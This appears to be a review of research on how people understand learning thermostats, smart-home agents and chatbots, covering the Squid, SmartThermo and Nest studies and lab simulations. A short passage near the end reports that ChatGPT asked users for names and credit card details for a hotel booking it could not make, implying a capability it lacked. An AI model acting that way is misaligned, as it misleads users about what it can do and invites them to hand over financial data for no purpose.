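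Each of the three designs was installed in ten households. The manual design did not learn, and users set temperatures for different prices with four sliders. In the direct learning design, each press of the plus or minus button updated a learned line relating price to temperature, and the thermostat immediately switched to the temperature on that line. In the indirect learning design, the thermostat kept the user's chosen temperature for an hour and then returned to the line, as Squid later did.

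In the direct design, a press could seem to do nothing. With Squid's starting values, for example, someone who asked for 20 degrees at 10p would move the line only from 19.55 to 19.7, and the display would stay at 19.5 until the next press. An antiques dealer noticed that she needed about four presses to gain half a degree and guessed that the control moved in tenths. Users of this design were mostly aware of the extra presses but did not say learning caused them.

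The researchers interviewed 26 of the 30 households at the end of the study. Among other things, they asked how people would explain the learning feature to a friend, a form of teach-back. Most learning-thermostat users who had formed a view knew that the thermostat was matching their temperatures to prices. The antiques dealer said, "It learns your tolerance for an increase in price." Alan and colleagues think a settings page that listed each past choice beside the price at the time helped users understand this. Nobody seemed interested in how the thermostat calculated a setpoint from those choices.

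Three users said they had never thought about what the thermostat was learning, although they had to press a button marked "save and learn" to confirm each change. Others thought it learned times. A PhD student in computer science believed it noted the time of day and whether it was a weekday or weekend, then tried to repeat the setting on other days. Another man said he was "guessing" that it would pick up something he did at the same time every day, so he may have formed the idea during the interview.

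Alan and colleagues report that this belief was more common in the indirect design than in the direct one, but not how many people held it. They suggest that people form better mental models when they see the results of learning directly. That is plausible, because an indirect user who turned the heating up got exactly what she asked for. When the line took over an hour later, the price had often changed, so she had little chance of connecting the new temperature with her correction. Most indirect users also misread the countdown on the screen. They thought the thermostat would return to the earlier saved setting after 60 minutes, but it actually went to the learned temperature for the price at that time.

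But people found the direct design frustrating. SmartThermo's users had liked the indirect design best, so McAreavey and colleagues copied it for Squid. People like using a thermostat that does what they tell it, but it gives them less evidence of what it has learned.

The difference between designs is also uncertain, because each had at most ten users in the interviews. Technical knowledge did not prevent misunderstanding in this small group. Alan and colleagues contrast the antiques dealer's accurate account with the accounts of two computer science PhD students who used the indirect design. When asked, none of the people with the mistaken belief had heard of Nest, a commercial thermostat that learns a household's schedule, or any other smart thermostat.

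Participants could also have got the idea from elsewhere, such as the heating programmers many of them already used at home. SmartThermo also had a schedule page with separate hours for weekdays and weekends, the division the PhD student described. But both learning designs included that page, so it cannot explain why the belief was more common in one of them.

Time is also closer than price to what people base their heating on. Participants said they turned the heating up or down according to who was at home, the weather, and whether they were showering or cooking. One teacher understood that the thermostat was following prices and disliked this, because she wanted the house cooler at night. The antiques dealer came home to a house that was far too warm and worked out that the thermostat must have learned to heat it at that price. People who thought SmartThermo learned times were wrong,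 but they had guessed sensibly what a useful thermostat would learn.

### Squid

Squid controlled a single radiator. McAreavey and colleagues suspected that SmartThermo's users had often wiped what it had learned because the same line applied to every hour of the week. They therefore gave Squid five profiles, called Nights, Mornings, Weekdays, Evenings and Weekends, each with its own line. Users could choose when each profile applied, and a manual change updated only the profile active at the time.

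They also showed users the model. Each profile had a page with a chart of the line, the "preferred temperature (if energy were free)" and a gauge of how sensitive to price the user seemed to be. A link led to four interactive charts of past choices, the model, its predictions and the day's temperatures. A log recorded every change with a reason, such as the current price and the active profile. The model has only one input and two learned numbers, so McAreavey and colleagues saw this as a test of whether lay users could understand one of the simplest learned models. If they could not, there would be little hope of explaining a more complicated one.

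Eighteen people in ten households completed the seven-week study in early 2023. All the households were middle class. All but one of the participants had a third-level education, and every participant called themselves a confident user of technology. The team had hoped to recruit 20 households from social housing but failed, and found nine of the ten through personal contacts. Each household had a half-hour training session at the start, four one-minute videos, which several people did not watch, and a weekly online check-in.

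After three weeks of ordinary use, the researchers interviewed the participants and found that none had a wrong model of what Squid learned. Theo, a medical writer, said that the system lowered the temperature a little when the price was high, and that if he turned it back up, the system presumably learned to lower it less. Ernesto, a research manager, described a negotiation in which the system proposes something cheaper, the user says it is too cold, and the two reach an agreement.

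People understood much less about how a correction changed the model. Theo did not know whether a correction applied to one profile or to all of them. Carrie, who knew Squid was recording her choices, said she hadn't really thought about it. Theo suggested that people may not realize in the moment that a setting will keep having effects. SmartThermo's button might have reminded them, but Squid's was labeled only "Save".

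Users had particular trouble with the parts of the charts that showed uncertainty. Two charts had a shaded region around Squid's best guess that widened when the guess was less certain. Maya, a postgraduate student, thought the region showed the range of temperatures her household wanted. Others misread the gauge, which had red segments at both ends for unusual values. Barış thought red on the left meant they were keeping the room cold, and Aris thought red meant "you are spending everything".

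Simone, a teacher, and Sam, an event worker, could not see how Squid knew what temperature they would prefer if energy were free. Simone always picked 19 but had seen a figure of over 20. McAreavey and colleagues say that several users lost sight of the fact that Squid was learning and predicting. But Simone and Sam's doubt was reasonable, because the figure could have come mostly from the researchers. Squid starts with a line relating temperature to price, which gives 19 degrees at 12.5p, the average price in the study, and 22 degrees when energy is free. A household that chose 19 at the average price would confirm this line, and Squid would then show the designers' initial guess of 22 as the household's own preference.

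The researchers also asked people to rank six parts of the interface from most used (6) to least used (1). Five couples answered jointly and eight people answered separately, giving 13 rankings.

| Part of the interface | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Panel with the temperature control | 6 |
| Weekly schedule | 4.08 |
| Profile page with the line and gauge | 3.15 |
| Chart of coming prices and setpoints | 2.31 |
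| Log of changes | 2.15 |
| The four detailed explanation charts | 1.46 |

Participants used the parts with controls more than those with only information, so the ranking partly shows what they needed to run the heating. The ranking also relies on participants' memory, because the researchers accidentally contaminated the records of page visits. The tablet was too small to show all four charts at once, which probably discouraged their use. Still, several participants said they were not curious. Kevin said he did not want to know how the algorithm worked as long as he felt comfortable. Isaad thought information was pointless if it did not lead to action.

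Vasalou, Gauthier and colleagues (2024, *In pursuit of thermal comfort*) followed the households of the same field study, including one that later dropped out, through the first three weeks. They found that the households had to do a good deal of hidden work before they could engage with the thermostat's learning. Saving energy was already part of how these households heated their homes, and a system that traded comfort against price did not always fit their routines.

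McAreavey and colleagues tested whether Squid's users chose lower temperatures at higher prices and found no statistically significant link for any of them. The same test on SmartThermo had found one for a fifth of users. Klara said she had completely forgotten about the prices, which were historical figures and did not affect her bill. Ender looked at them out of interest but generally set 21.5°C regardless. Squid's users could correctly explain that it learned how they traded warmth against price, but their choices gave it almost no such trade-offs to learn from.

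### Noticing when someone has tampered with the learning

In the last four weeks, the researchers tested whether participants could diagnose interference with Squid. They tampered with each household's system six times without warning, always to make it choose lower temperatures. Sometimes they added false manual changes to the record, sometimes they also hid the evidence, and sometimes they falsified the prices that Squid relied on. The participants had attended another training session on what to look for and how to respond, and each household could earn a £10 voucher for every correct diagnosis.

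The task is a demanding test of a mental model because a person has to know what Squid should be doing given everything that has happened. The participants all said that false changes left in the log were the easiest to spot. Hidden changes were harder, and false prices were much harder still. McAreavey and colleagues report these results in the participants' words and give no count of how many cases each household caught.

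Most people relied on the log. Isaad treated any entry he had not made as proof of tampering. This method could detect visible false changes but not the other two kinds. Some people watched the gauge or checked that the line on the profile page still sloped downwards, and a few turned such checks into rigid rules. Klara once concluded that something had gone wrong just because the gauge was in the red.

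Simone and Maya did better by reasoning from the model. Each noticed that Squid had chosen a very low temperature although the line looked normal, and worked out that the price must be wrong. Maya also became suspicious of a 15-degree setpoint, but she checked the chart and saw that 15 was right for a price of about 30p. In both cases they needed to know that Squid uses the line to choose a temperature for each price. Few other findings in the study show an explanation changing what someone decided.

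Maya also said she could never be sure whether an odd reading came from an attack, because she and her partner could cause odd readings themselves by changing the temperature too often. Carrie often found her gauge in the red and thought her own settings were partly responsible.

The researchers had taught households to reset a profile as a remedy, but a reset also erased what the profile had learned from them. Resets of a single profile rose from 0.7 per household in the first phase to 6.1 in the second, and manual changes fell from 31 in three weeks to about 20 in four weeks. Ernesto said he gave up because he expected another attack to make him start again.

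### Did Squid's users understand it better?

McAreavey and colleagues conclude that Squid's users had better mental models than SmartThermo's users did, but acknowledge that two separate studies cannot show why. They suggest the profiles and the explanations as possible reasons. The two systems used nearly the same learning algorithm, but almost everything else differed.

Because Squid had profiles, a belief that would be wrong about SmartThermo could be right about Squid. Simone explained that people had to make a change at least once in each profile, so that the system would know their target temperature for "a Monday morning or weekday or weekend", and that it then lowered the temperature as prices rose. McAreavey and colleagues rightly call this accurate, since Squid kept separate lines for separate parts of the week. A SmartThermo user who gave the first half of that account would have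 been wrong to think that it learned times. If Helen had corrected Squid at six in the evening, the Evenings line would have moved but the Weekdays line would not, so anyone who expected no change at two the next afternoon would have been right. To find out whether a Squid user wrongly thought that it learned times, a researcher would have to ask about two different hours within one profile.

Squid's users also had more help. Its researchers trained every household for half an hour and checked in weekly, while Alan and colleagues describe no comparable training. Alan and colleagues asked people to explain the learning feature in their own words. Squid's researchers asked participants to comment on charts of temperature against price, which were unlikely to prompt anyone to say that the thermostat learns bedtimes.

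The sample may be part of the explanation. Squid's participants were well educated, and people recruited through researchers' friends may have been unusually willing to learn. SmartThermo's households included a gas engineer, a nanny and several retired people. But education alone would probably not have removed the mistake, because two of the people whose accounts Alan and colleagues found less accurate were doctoral students in computer science.

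McAreavey and colleagues write that three of 20 SmartThermo users had not thought about what it learned. But four of the 30 households gave no interview, and Alan and colleagues do not say which designs those households had, so the true denominator is between 16 and 20. The number who held the mistaken belief is also unknown. Alan and colleagues quote or mention three indirect users who seem to have held it, out of ten at most, while none of Squid's ten households did. If three households across the two groups were going to make the mistake whichever thermostat they had, all three would fall in the same group by chance about 21% of the time. If the real number was five, all five would do so only about 3% of the time. Counting Squid's 18 participants instead of its ten households would make the evidence look stronger than it is, because couples learned about Squid together and often gave joint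 answers.

McAreavey and colleagues calculate that Squid's households made over 28 manual changes for every reset before the tampering began, compared with fewer than three in SmartThermo's direct design and 13 in its indirect one. They take this as a sign that Squid's profiles reduced users' frustration. But Squid's 28 changes were spread over five profiles, so each profile had learned from far fewer. In SmartThermo, moving the price sliders on the settings page also erased what the thermostat had learned, so some of those resets may have come from people who only wanted to state their preferences directly.

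The claim that Squid's users understood better is therefore unproven. It may be true, since Squid's log gave the price as the reason for each automatic change. Alan and colleagues had similarly recommended regularly notifying users of what the thermostat had learned. A trial that gave some households the log and others the same thermostat without it could show whether the log improves understanding.

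In both studies, most people could say that the thermostat linked temperature with price, but hardly anyone could say how much one correction changed or where else it would take effect. Neither study compared interview answers with the same person's predictions, so even the good explanations may have been less useful in practice than they sounded.

### Three homes where nobody explained the learning

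In a third deployment, described in *Living with an autonomous spatiotemporal home heating system*, Kruusimagi, Sharples and Robinson (2017) put electric heaters, motion sensors and temperature sensors into three homes from February to July 2015. The software divided the day into ten-minute steps, learned when people were likely to be in each room, and switched the heaters on early enough to warm the room before anyone arrived. It did not take prices into account. The researchers told the five residents, most of them postgraduate students, very little, and gave them a phone app for changing the temperature, giving feedback on comfort and entering times when they would be away.

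The researchers interviewed each household three times and asked for a diagram of how the system worked. They waited until the last interview to say that a computer had also been deciding when to heat. They then asked the residents how they thought it had made those decisions, before explaining how it had.

Carl, who lived alone, came closest to recognising that the system learned without being told. He worked irregular hours, and when he stopped working late at night, the lounge heater still came on at two in the morning. He described the system as something like a timer that was trying to work itself out for him. Diane, who lived with Paul, said that the heaters clicked on and off to maintain the temperature she had asked for. Her account matches the feedback theory of an ordinary thermostat and leaves out the learning. When heaters came on by themselves, she and Paul thought it was random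 or a fault. John and Mildred described a system that responded only to their commands.

Once they knew that a computer had been involved, all three households could suggest something sensible. Carl thought that it copied his settings, varying them somewhat depending on whether the motion sensor detected him. Diane thought that it might have learned to turn the heating on when they were in and the room was below 16 degrees. John guessed that it used their comfort feedback to find their ideal temperature. He was right about the feedback but missed how it decided when to heat. Diane and John had not formed these ideas about learning in months of living with the heaters, but did so after one sentence from the interviewer. Squid's participants had known from the first day that their system learned, which may account for much of their apparent advantage.

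Kruusimagi and colleagues had also expected the app to make a difference. In two homes, it showed a graph of each room's temperature from two hours in the past to two hours ahead, while Diane and Paul's version showed only the current temperature. Residents' explanations were no better in the homes with the graph. This is weak evidence about graphs in general, because nothing in the app explained that the graph showed a plan, and John and Mildred, who had the graph, rarely needed their heaters because their neighbours' heating kept their home warm. The researchers call for a larger and more controlled study.

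The residents mostly worked out what the system was doing from things the designers had not intended as explanations, such as the click of a plug or an unexpectedly hot room. The app sent each household nearly seven notifications a day, asking for comfort feedback or whether the heating should be on in a room where the system had not predicted anyone would be. People opened 1.8% of them. Yet Diane and Paul realised from these messages, and not from the rest of the app, that the heating system could tell where they were. When Diane got a notification at work about the heating in the bathroom, she knew that Paul had just got up.

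## Interviews about commercial learning thermostats and smart-home agents

Unlike the teams behind SmartThermo and Squid, researchers who study a commercial thermostat usually don't know its learning algorithm. They can record what owners believe, but can check only beliefs about what the thermostat visibly did.

The best-studied example is the Nest, which went on sale in the United States in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Its Auto-Schedule feature built a weekly timetable of target temperatures from the changes people made by hand, and kept revising it. Its Auto-Away feature switched to an energy-saving temperature when a motion sensor in the wall unit had detected nobody for about two hours. Owners could edit the timetable or turn either feature off.

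### What Nest owners thought it learned

Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households in 2012, mostly by phone and for about 45 minutes each. Ten households also kept a diary for three weeks, noting when people came and went, what they changed and how they felt about their Nest thermostat. Every week they sent screenshots of the schedule and of the log of when the heating or cooling had run, and the researchers compared these with the diaries. The sample was unusual in that many of the owners worked in software, and in 18 of the 19 households a man was in charge of the thermostat.

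Most owners liked the Nest, largely because it looked good and they could control it from a phone, but they disagreed about how well it learned. Yang and Newman write that more than half found it remembered their settings well enough, but they list only nine of the 23, and eight who thought it did not learn well. Many of the owners who were satisfied with the learning kept regular hours or a steady temperature.

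A software designer in California was happy with his Nest in February but was thinking of removing it by August. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down for her. He said the Nest then concluded, "Okay, you're going to want to do this every day," and added that the family didn't live by the clock. His explanation was probably right, but it did not help him much, because the Nest gave him no convenient way to mark a change as temporary when he made it. Yang and Newman suggest adding one, but they note that people may not know at the time that they are making an exception.

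Other owners were unsure how the learning worked. One software developer wondered how many changes the Nest needed before it could make a schedule, whether hourly adjustments would confuse it, and what happened when several people in a house adjusted it. An interaction designer could not tell whether the learning had finished. He wrote in his diary that the instructions basically asked for trust, "perhaps before trust is earned", and decided that setting the schedule by hand looked easier.

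Several owners concluded that the Nest simply memorised whatever they did. One had played with his new thermostat all week and found that the resulting schedule was "all over the map". He erased it and started again, limiting himself to three changes a day so that the Nest would have less to memorise. This was a sensible response, but the theory was incomplete. *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014), which reanalyses the same interviews, quotes an owner who found that a setting he had made on a Wednesday had also appeared on Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday. In his house, at least, the Nest was generalising from one day to others.

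Whether a researcher can mark such beliefs depends on whether the evidence shows up on a screen:

| What an owner believed | What a researcher could check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It turns one-off changes into habits | The schedule | True |
| It only memorises my changes | The schedule | Incomplete, since it copied one man's change to other days |
| It knows what temperature we like at various times | The schedule | False for one of the couple's two Nests, which had no schedule |
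| It stopped learning because I deleted some settings | Only the order of events | Unknown |
| Auto-Away stopped because we told it too often that we were at home | Only the order of events | Unknown |

The man who held the last belief had pressed the Nest to correct it whenever it wrongly treated the house as empty. When Auto-Away later stopped coming on, he thought he had taught it to stop. Months afterwards he decided that the Nest was on the wrong wall for detecting people. Both explanations are plausible, and an interviewer who can't see the algorithm can't tell which is right. The man who had deleted settings couldn't tell what had caused the failure either, and said it was "probably my fault".

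Distrust of Auto-Away also led to odd behaviour. A software developer in Arizona was working at home when the house warmed to about 80°F (27°C) because the Nest had classed him as away. He turned Auto-Away off, then walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours in case it still needed to detect him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He regretted turning the feature off but left it off, expecting it to fail again.

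Yang and Newman observed that owners usually wanted to understand the Nest only when something had gone wrong. They therefore recommend giving small explanations during things people already do, such as changing the temperature. This fits the behavior of Squid's users, who rarely opened the detailed charts but did use the panel with the temperature control.

### The same owners a year later

In August and September 2013, Yang and colleagues went back to nine of the households and interviewed 15 people, who had by then owned a Nest for 12 to 21 months. Many could not remember when they had last looked at the schedule. One man said, "We just use it as a regular thermostat." Only two said explicitly that they still paid attention to the Nest to save energy.

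According to MIT Technology Review's *EmTech* (2014), a Nest vice president told a conference that users touched their thermostats 1.6 times a day on average. This is compatible with the follow-up, in which most people still changed the temperature directly but had stopped checking what the Nest learned from those changes.

The researchers asked everyone to look at their current schedule and energy log before or during the interview, and five people in four of the nine households were surprised. The Arizona developer had set the Nest to "Away" for a weekend, believing this saved energy. But his "Away" temperature, which he had never changed after installing the Nest, was 80°F, and on working days he let the house reach 85°F (29°C) while he was out. The air conditioning therefore worked harder when he was away for a weekend than when he was at work. Another couple found that their house had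 been cooled during a weekend when nobody was there.

One woman said that the Nest sensed when her family was at home and knew what temperature they wanted at various times. Her husband then found that one of their two Nests had no schedule, although its learning feature was on. The couple hadn't noticed, presumably because the house was comfortable enough. When asked why he had faith in his Nest, another owner said that it was "a computerized thing", that it was fancy, and that it lit up when he put his hand near it.

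Unlike the new owners, who had detailed wrong theories, these people had only a general belief that the thermostat was taking care of things, and nothing in daily life contradicted it. Yang and colleagues point out that these owners would probably never have found the problems without the interview. The follow-up therefore corrected some of the beliefs it was meant to record. One woman who had just learned that her Nest ran while she was away said she might start checking it, then admitted that she wouldn't.

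Ten of the original households did not take part in the follow-up, and all the owners had the first version of the Nest, so their specific beliefs about it may not apply to later thermostats. The loss of interest is more likely to be general, because it happened even among people who had paid a high price for a new gadget and enjoyed it at first.

### Smart thermostats and the old theories

In *Evolving interaction*, Tamas, O'Brien and Santana Quintero (2023) asked whether the valve and feedback theories, which researchers had found among users of ordinary thermostats, still apply to owners of smart ones. They drew ten diagrams of users' mental models and developed three into detailed case studies. All the participants held the feedback theory, whereas only 12 of the 25 British householders interviewed by Goodhew and colleagues had described feedback, and four had described a valve.

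None of these ten people held the valve theory, which looks like progress, but the sample is too small to show that the theory has disappeared. If 16% of smart-thermostat users held it, as in Goodhew and colleagues' sample, about 17% of groups of ten would include nobody who did. People who buy a smart thermostat may also already know more about heating.

The feedback theory also doesn't explain how a learning thermostat chooses its target temperature. Tamas and colleagues found common misconceptions in their case studies, and some users felt so overwhelmed by the complexity that they avoided features such as programming. But they judged that, overall, people's mental models were good enough for them to use the thermostats effectively. The feedback theory is enough for someone who sets the temperature by hand and ignores the other features.

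### Overlooking one's own influence

The study of Squid by Vasalou and colleagues shows how knowing the algorithm helps researchers. In each of 11 households, they toured the home, installed Squid on one radiator, then asked the residents to describe the previous day using a drawing of a clock. They returned for a second interview two or three weeks later, and also had a log of every temperature people chose.

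Ten of the 12 people who mainly operated Squid took great care to keep the room at the temperature they liked, which trained Squid to give price less weight. Yet some of them still described it as a system that weighed price against comfort, as it had at first. Ernesto, for example, described a negotiation between himself and the AI. McAreavey and colleagues counted this as a good description of what Squid learns, and it did describe the design well. Vasalou and colleagues read it as a sign that Ernesto had not noticed how far his own choices had reduced the AI's part in the negotiation. Both readings are fair, because a person can be right about a learned system's general rule and out of date about its current state.

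Sam tried out conflicting temperatures, such as 7 and 18 degrees, then worried that Squid was unstable, without connecting this to the earlier testing. Hayford made precise adjustments to his temperatures as the price changed and expected Squid to match them. When it didn't, he doubted its value. Squid could not have reproduced every choice, because it treated the choices as noisy and fitted a straight line through them.

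Others understood the thermostat better but could not be there to teach it at the right time. Hayford was asleep during his night profile, and Ernesto's morning profile had ended by the time he finished the school run. Carrie understood that a correction counts only for the profile then in force, so she set her morning profile to end at 6:45, before she left for the office, which let her set the weekday profile's temperature on her way out.

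The sample was as narrow as in the other Squid study, and three weeks is too short to show whether Sam or Hayford would eventually have worked out how their actions were affecting the system.

### Acting out agents that nobody owns yet

Researchers can study how people would understand a future product by having them act out living with it. In *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants*, Chiang, Chou and colleagues (2020) did this in a laboratory furnished as a living room with 20 people in Taiwan, aged 20 to 33, most of whom were not especially technical. The researchers told participants that an agent watched them through a ceiling camera, predicted what they wanted and switched on the light, fan, television or air conditioner. In fact, a team member switched on the appliances, following a script.

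Each participant acted out 12 scenes, such as waking up and wanting the light on. The agent might act too early, too late or wrongly, and it might announce its action beforehand, afterwards or not at all. Many announcements included a confidence level, such as "I have 20% confidence that you want to turn on the lights". Participants thought aloud during each scene and answered questions after it.

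Most participants took confidence to mean something like probability or accuracy. But one thought it meant how sensitive the system was, another that it predicted her own confidence in the action, and a third that it was a sort of urge on the agent's part. One man thought it made the agent sound like a reluctant secretary. Another participant wondered whether 20% might mean high confidence, since the other side would be 80%. Nine people preferred a number, and seven preferred words such as "high".

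People used the agent's confidence figure to judge it. They forgave mistakes made with low confidence and resented those made with high confidence. When the agent did the right thing with 20% confidence, some put it down to luck, and one said the prediction was still wrong because the figure should have been higher. This last person misunderstood probability. An agent with accurate confidence figures will be right one time in five when it reports 20%, so a single success does not show that the figure was too low.

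Participants did not always see a wrong action as a mistake. One man wanted the air conditioner on, but the agent turned on the television, and he decided that it was predicting his next move. Such charitable interpretations could cause problems with a real system, which might treat the lack of a correction as approval.

Participants had four ways of improving the agent, each of which assumes something about how it works:

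| What they would do | Example | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Configure it | Raise its confidence by hand, or set the distance at which it reacts | It follows thresholds that a user can adjust |
| Teach it | Repeat the same gesture and give the same feedback | It learns from examples |
| Simplify the room | Move the air conditioner's remote away from the television's | It confuses situations that look alike |
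| Comply with it | Stare at the light switch | It reacts to certain signals, which the user can supply |

A few people would do none of these, because they thought fixing errors was the engineers' job. Of the 11 who mentioned how long learning should take, nine expected the agent to learn their routines within a week, and two of those nine expected it within three days.

The assumptions in the table suggest what buyers might try, but they can't be judged right or wrong about how this agent learned, because it followed a script and did not learn. One participant, for example, guessed that the television had come on because she was facing it while reading. The researchers also assigned the confidence figures at random, so participants could not have discovered over time how reliable they were. And 12 scenes in an afternoon are too few to produce the boredom or habit that set in among Nest owners.

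### Explaining heating that seems to misbehave

Skrebe and Stumpf (2017), in *An exploratory study to design constrained engagement in smart heating systems*, used imagined situations in a similar way. They asked 14 people in London, only one of whom had smart heating, to respond to five scenarios about a hybrid heat pump, which can heat a home with either electricity or gas. The researcher and the participant sketched the screen together as they talked, including the explanation it would show.

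Skrebe and Stumpf chose scenarios that would clash with ordinary ideas about heating. In one, the participant wakes at five in the morning in a warm room with the pump humming, because the system needs two hours to warm the house for the morning. Someone who thinks of heating as a tap, or as a switch on a timer, has no reason to expect this. In another, the system turns the heating off while demand on the electricity network is high, and the participant loses a £5 rebate if they override it three times in a month.

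Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues report in *Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior* that people wanted to step in when they were uncomfortable or when the system did something unexpected, and that a suitable explanation could persuade them to leave it alone. They wanted to know what the system was doing, why, and what they would gain. Many found the more complicated graphs confusing.

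The team then tested explanations on 60 people in four groups of 15. Each group saw five simulated heating situations with a text explanation, a graph, both or neither. People who got explanations, especially text, described the system's behaviour better in their own words, but did not feel they understood it any better. People's trust in the system was related to how well they felt they understood it (a correlation of about 0.6), but not to how well they actually understood it.

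As the title says, these designers wanted to stop users from interfering. That makes sense for a heat pump that works best when left alone. But a thermostat that learns from corrections loses information it needs if its owner is persuaded by an explanation not to make a justified correction. Neither study could test this, since the participants never felt cold and the simulated system never learned.

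### Teaching an agent

Designers can let people train a system instead of explaining it to them. For *User Involvement in Training Smart Home Agents*, Sieger, Hermann and colleagues first showed 303 people in Germany online videos of two training methods. In one video, a resident told the home what he was doing, as in "I watch TV". In the other, he told the home whether it had just done the right thing. The researchers expected people to find the first method easier to control, because it is clearer what the system can do with the information. But participants rated the second slightly higher, at 3.86 against 3.66 out of 5.

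Thirty other people, aged 18 to 63, then spent time in a laboratory flat. Each chose three activities from a list that included reading, making tea and exercising, and pressed a button in an app at the start and end of each. The researchers told them the home would link these labels to readings from its motion sensors. Each participant then repeated one activity, and the light came on.

| Rating out of 7 | Before | After |
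|---|---|---|
| I understand how AI works | 4.33 | 5.20 |
| AI is controllable | 4.67 | 5.33 |
| AI is useful | 6.40 | 6.70 |

The table paraphrases the original wording. All the changes it lists are statistically significant, but they are changes in how people felt. The sensors were fake and the experimenter switched on the light, so the participants gained no experience of a learning system. They did hear a correct outline of how such training works, and some may have learned from that. When Sieger and colleagues asked what had improved people's understanding, six credited taking part, while five mentioned the experimenter's explanations or seeing the result. No comparison group heard the explanation without doing the training.

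The interviews also revealed a misunderstanding that did not show up in the ratings. Participants often did not distinguish between recognising an activity and knowing how to respond to it. A home that can detect when someone is reading still has to learn, or be told, that readers want the lamp on. Sieger and colleagues warn that a company could use this kind of participation to win trust for a system that does not deserve it.

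People were more patient here than in Chiang and colleagues' study, depending on the purpose. Many would spend little time training a home for comfort, but nearly all said they would train a system for much longer if it helped an elderly relative live safely, and some set no limit. They said this after an hour or so in a laboratory, and the Nest owners' loss of interest is a reason to doubt that they would do it.

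### One device, several people

Acted-out studies usually put one person in the room, while most homes contain several. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) reviews 541 studies from seven disciplines, found through a search that ended in May 2026 and through the studies' reference lists. The review identifies four recurring tensions in smart heating. One is between automation and residents' ability to act for themselves, as with the Nest owner with the pregnant daughter. Another is between personalisation and negotiation, because a system tries to learn a person's preferences, but people settle the temperature of a shared room among themselves.

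The interview studies give only a partial picture of how understanding differs within a household. Of Yang and Newman's 19 households, 18 had more than one adult, but the researchers interviewed a second person in just four. Their main interviewee had usually bought and installed the Nest, and so probably knew the most about it. In the Squid study, one adult mostly operated the system in eight of the nine two-adult homes. Vasalou and colleagues spoke each week mostly with one member of each household, and based much of their analysis on the main users. The less involved partner may have a simpler model, a wrong one, or none, and these studies provide little evidence of which.

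Other people in a household also train a learning thermostat when they change the temperature. One Nest owner, a professor with a family of four, refused to let it learn because he thought the others set extreme temperatures and forgot to change them before going out. He understood that the thermostat would treat everyone's changes alike, so he wrote the schedule himself.

A user with a correct model of a thermostat can still reach a false conclusion by overlooking other people in the household. Suppose Ruth uses her thermostat's app to delete a setting that heats the house to 23 degrees on Sunday evenings. On the next two Sundays, while she is out, her son is cold after football and turns the dial to 23, so the thermostat learns the setting again. Ruth sees it return and decides that deleting doesn't work. A researcher who interviewed only her would record a mistake about how to correct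 the thermostat, when she just didn't know what her son had done. Interviewing both of them, with a record of who turned the dial, would show this.

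## Interviews and drawings about voice assistants and chatbots

Voice assistants and chatbots answer in sentences, which gives users far more to interpret than a thermostat does. Users compare these systems with people, who until recently were the only ones who could hold a conversation. Users can also ask the system how it works. The answer may be wrong, because a chatbot produces a description of itself the same way it produces any other text, and the fluency of the description doesn't show whether it is accurate.

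A chatbot's questions can mislead users about what it can do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people in the United States to book a hotel with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini. At the time, ChatGPT could not make a booking, even with an add-on from the travel company Expedia, but it still responded to booking requests by asking for names, room preferences and credit card details. Users would reasonably conclude that it could book the room, because a person who asks for a card number usually can. By the time the researchers submitted their paper, OpenAI and Google had changed their chatbots to stop asking for financial details.

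### Comparisons with people and with older machines

Comparing a system to a person, such as a chatbot to a keen new intern, is a form of mental model. The comparison can affect how people talk to the system and what they expect from it.

In *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, Hoefer describes how 18 people used a calendar that turned spoken accounts of their day into entries. They thought aloud while trying a manual version, a voice version and a combination of the two. Some spoke cautiously, in clipped statements such as "9 am ate breakfast". One of them was used to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, interrupting at every pause. Another, who had used Zoom's automatic transcripts, assumed it was necessary to "speak like a computer". Other participants told long stories, with events out of order and corrections along the way, and the calendar generally handled these well. One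 participant thought of the AI as "a friendly, helpful little guy in the computer".

The computer science students were the most cautious, while people with less experience of technology were more willing to talk to the calendar as they would to a friend. Imagining a little guy in the computer is a less accurate way to think of a language model than imagining a transcription program, but here it led to better use. Norman's calculator users also did well with models that were wrong but functional. Hoefer used a small convenience sample and reports no count of who spoke in which way, so the pattern is only an impression.

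People may also keep judging a system by what an older version could do. Hoefer cites research on people who learned early on how little Siri and Amazon's Alexa could do, and did not test the assistants' limits again after they had improved, so their once-accurate models became outdated. A Nest owner who gave up on a feature after one bad week made the same kind of mistake if the feature later improved.

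People are especially likely to personify AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), researchers have often reduced users' mental models to "anthropomorphism", the habit of seeing human traits in nonhuman things, and this misses a good deal. A person can treat a companion as a separate party with its own information without believing that it is human. For example, a user might explain a quarrel with her sister from the beginning, as she would to a stranger, because she correctly assumes that the companion has only the information she has typed.

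*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), a survey of American adults from March 2025, found that 65% of people who used language models had held a spoken conversation with one, and that 49% thought the models were smarter than themselves. The second figure is hard to interpret as a belief about how the models work, because one person may mean that a chatbot knows more facts and another that it has better judgement. The difference matters because we expect a clever person to recognise when they don't know something, and chatbots often give no sign that they don't know.

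### What people draw

Horstmann, Strathmann and colleagues (2023), in *Alexa, What's Inside of You*, asked 26 people at a citizen science workshop to draw how they imagined that a voice assistant works. They then sorted the drawings by how much of a theory each one contained. Every drawing had the same basic sequence, in which the user says something, something happens and the assistant answers. The researchers looked for detail at each stage:

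| Stage | Drawings that explained it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the request | 13 of 26 | Audio recording, speech processing |
| Working out a response | 6 of 26 | Searching a database, sorting data into categories |
| Producing the answer | 5 of 26 | Speech synthesis |

All 26 people had at least a basic functional model, but 20 of them drew nothing about how the assistant gets from a question to an answer. Some may have had ideas they couldn't draw, since a decision process is much harder to draw than a microphone. On the other hand, people who volunteer for a science workshop are probably more curious than the average Alexa owner, so the general public may have even less of a theory about how the assistant works.

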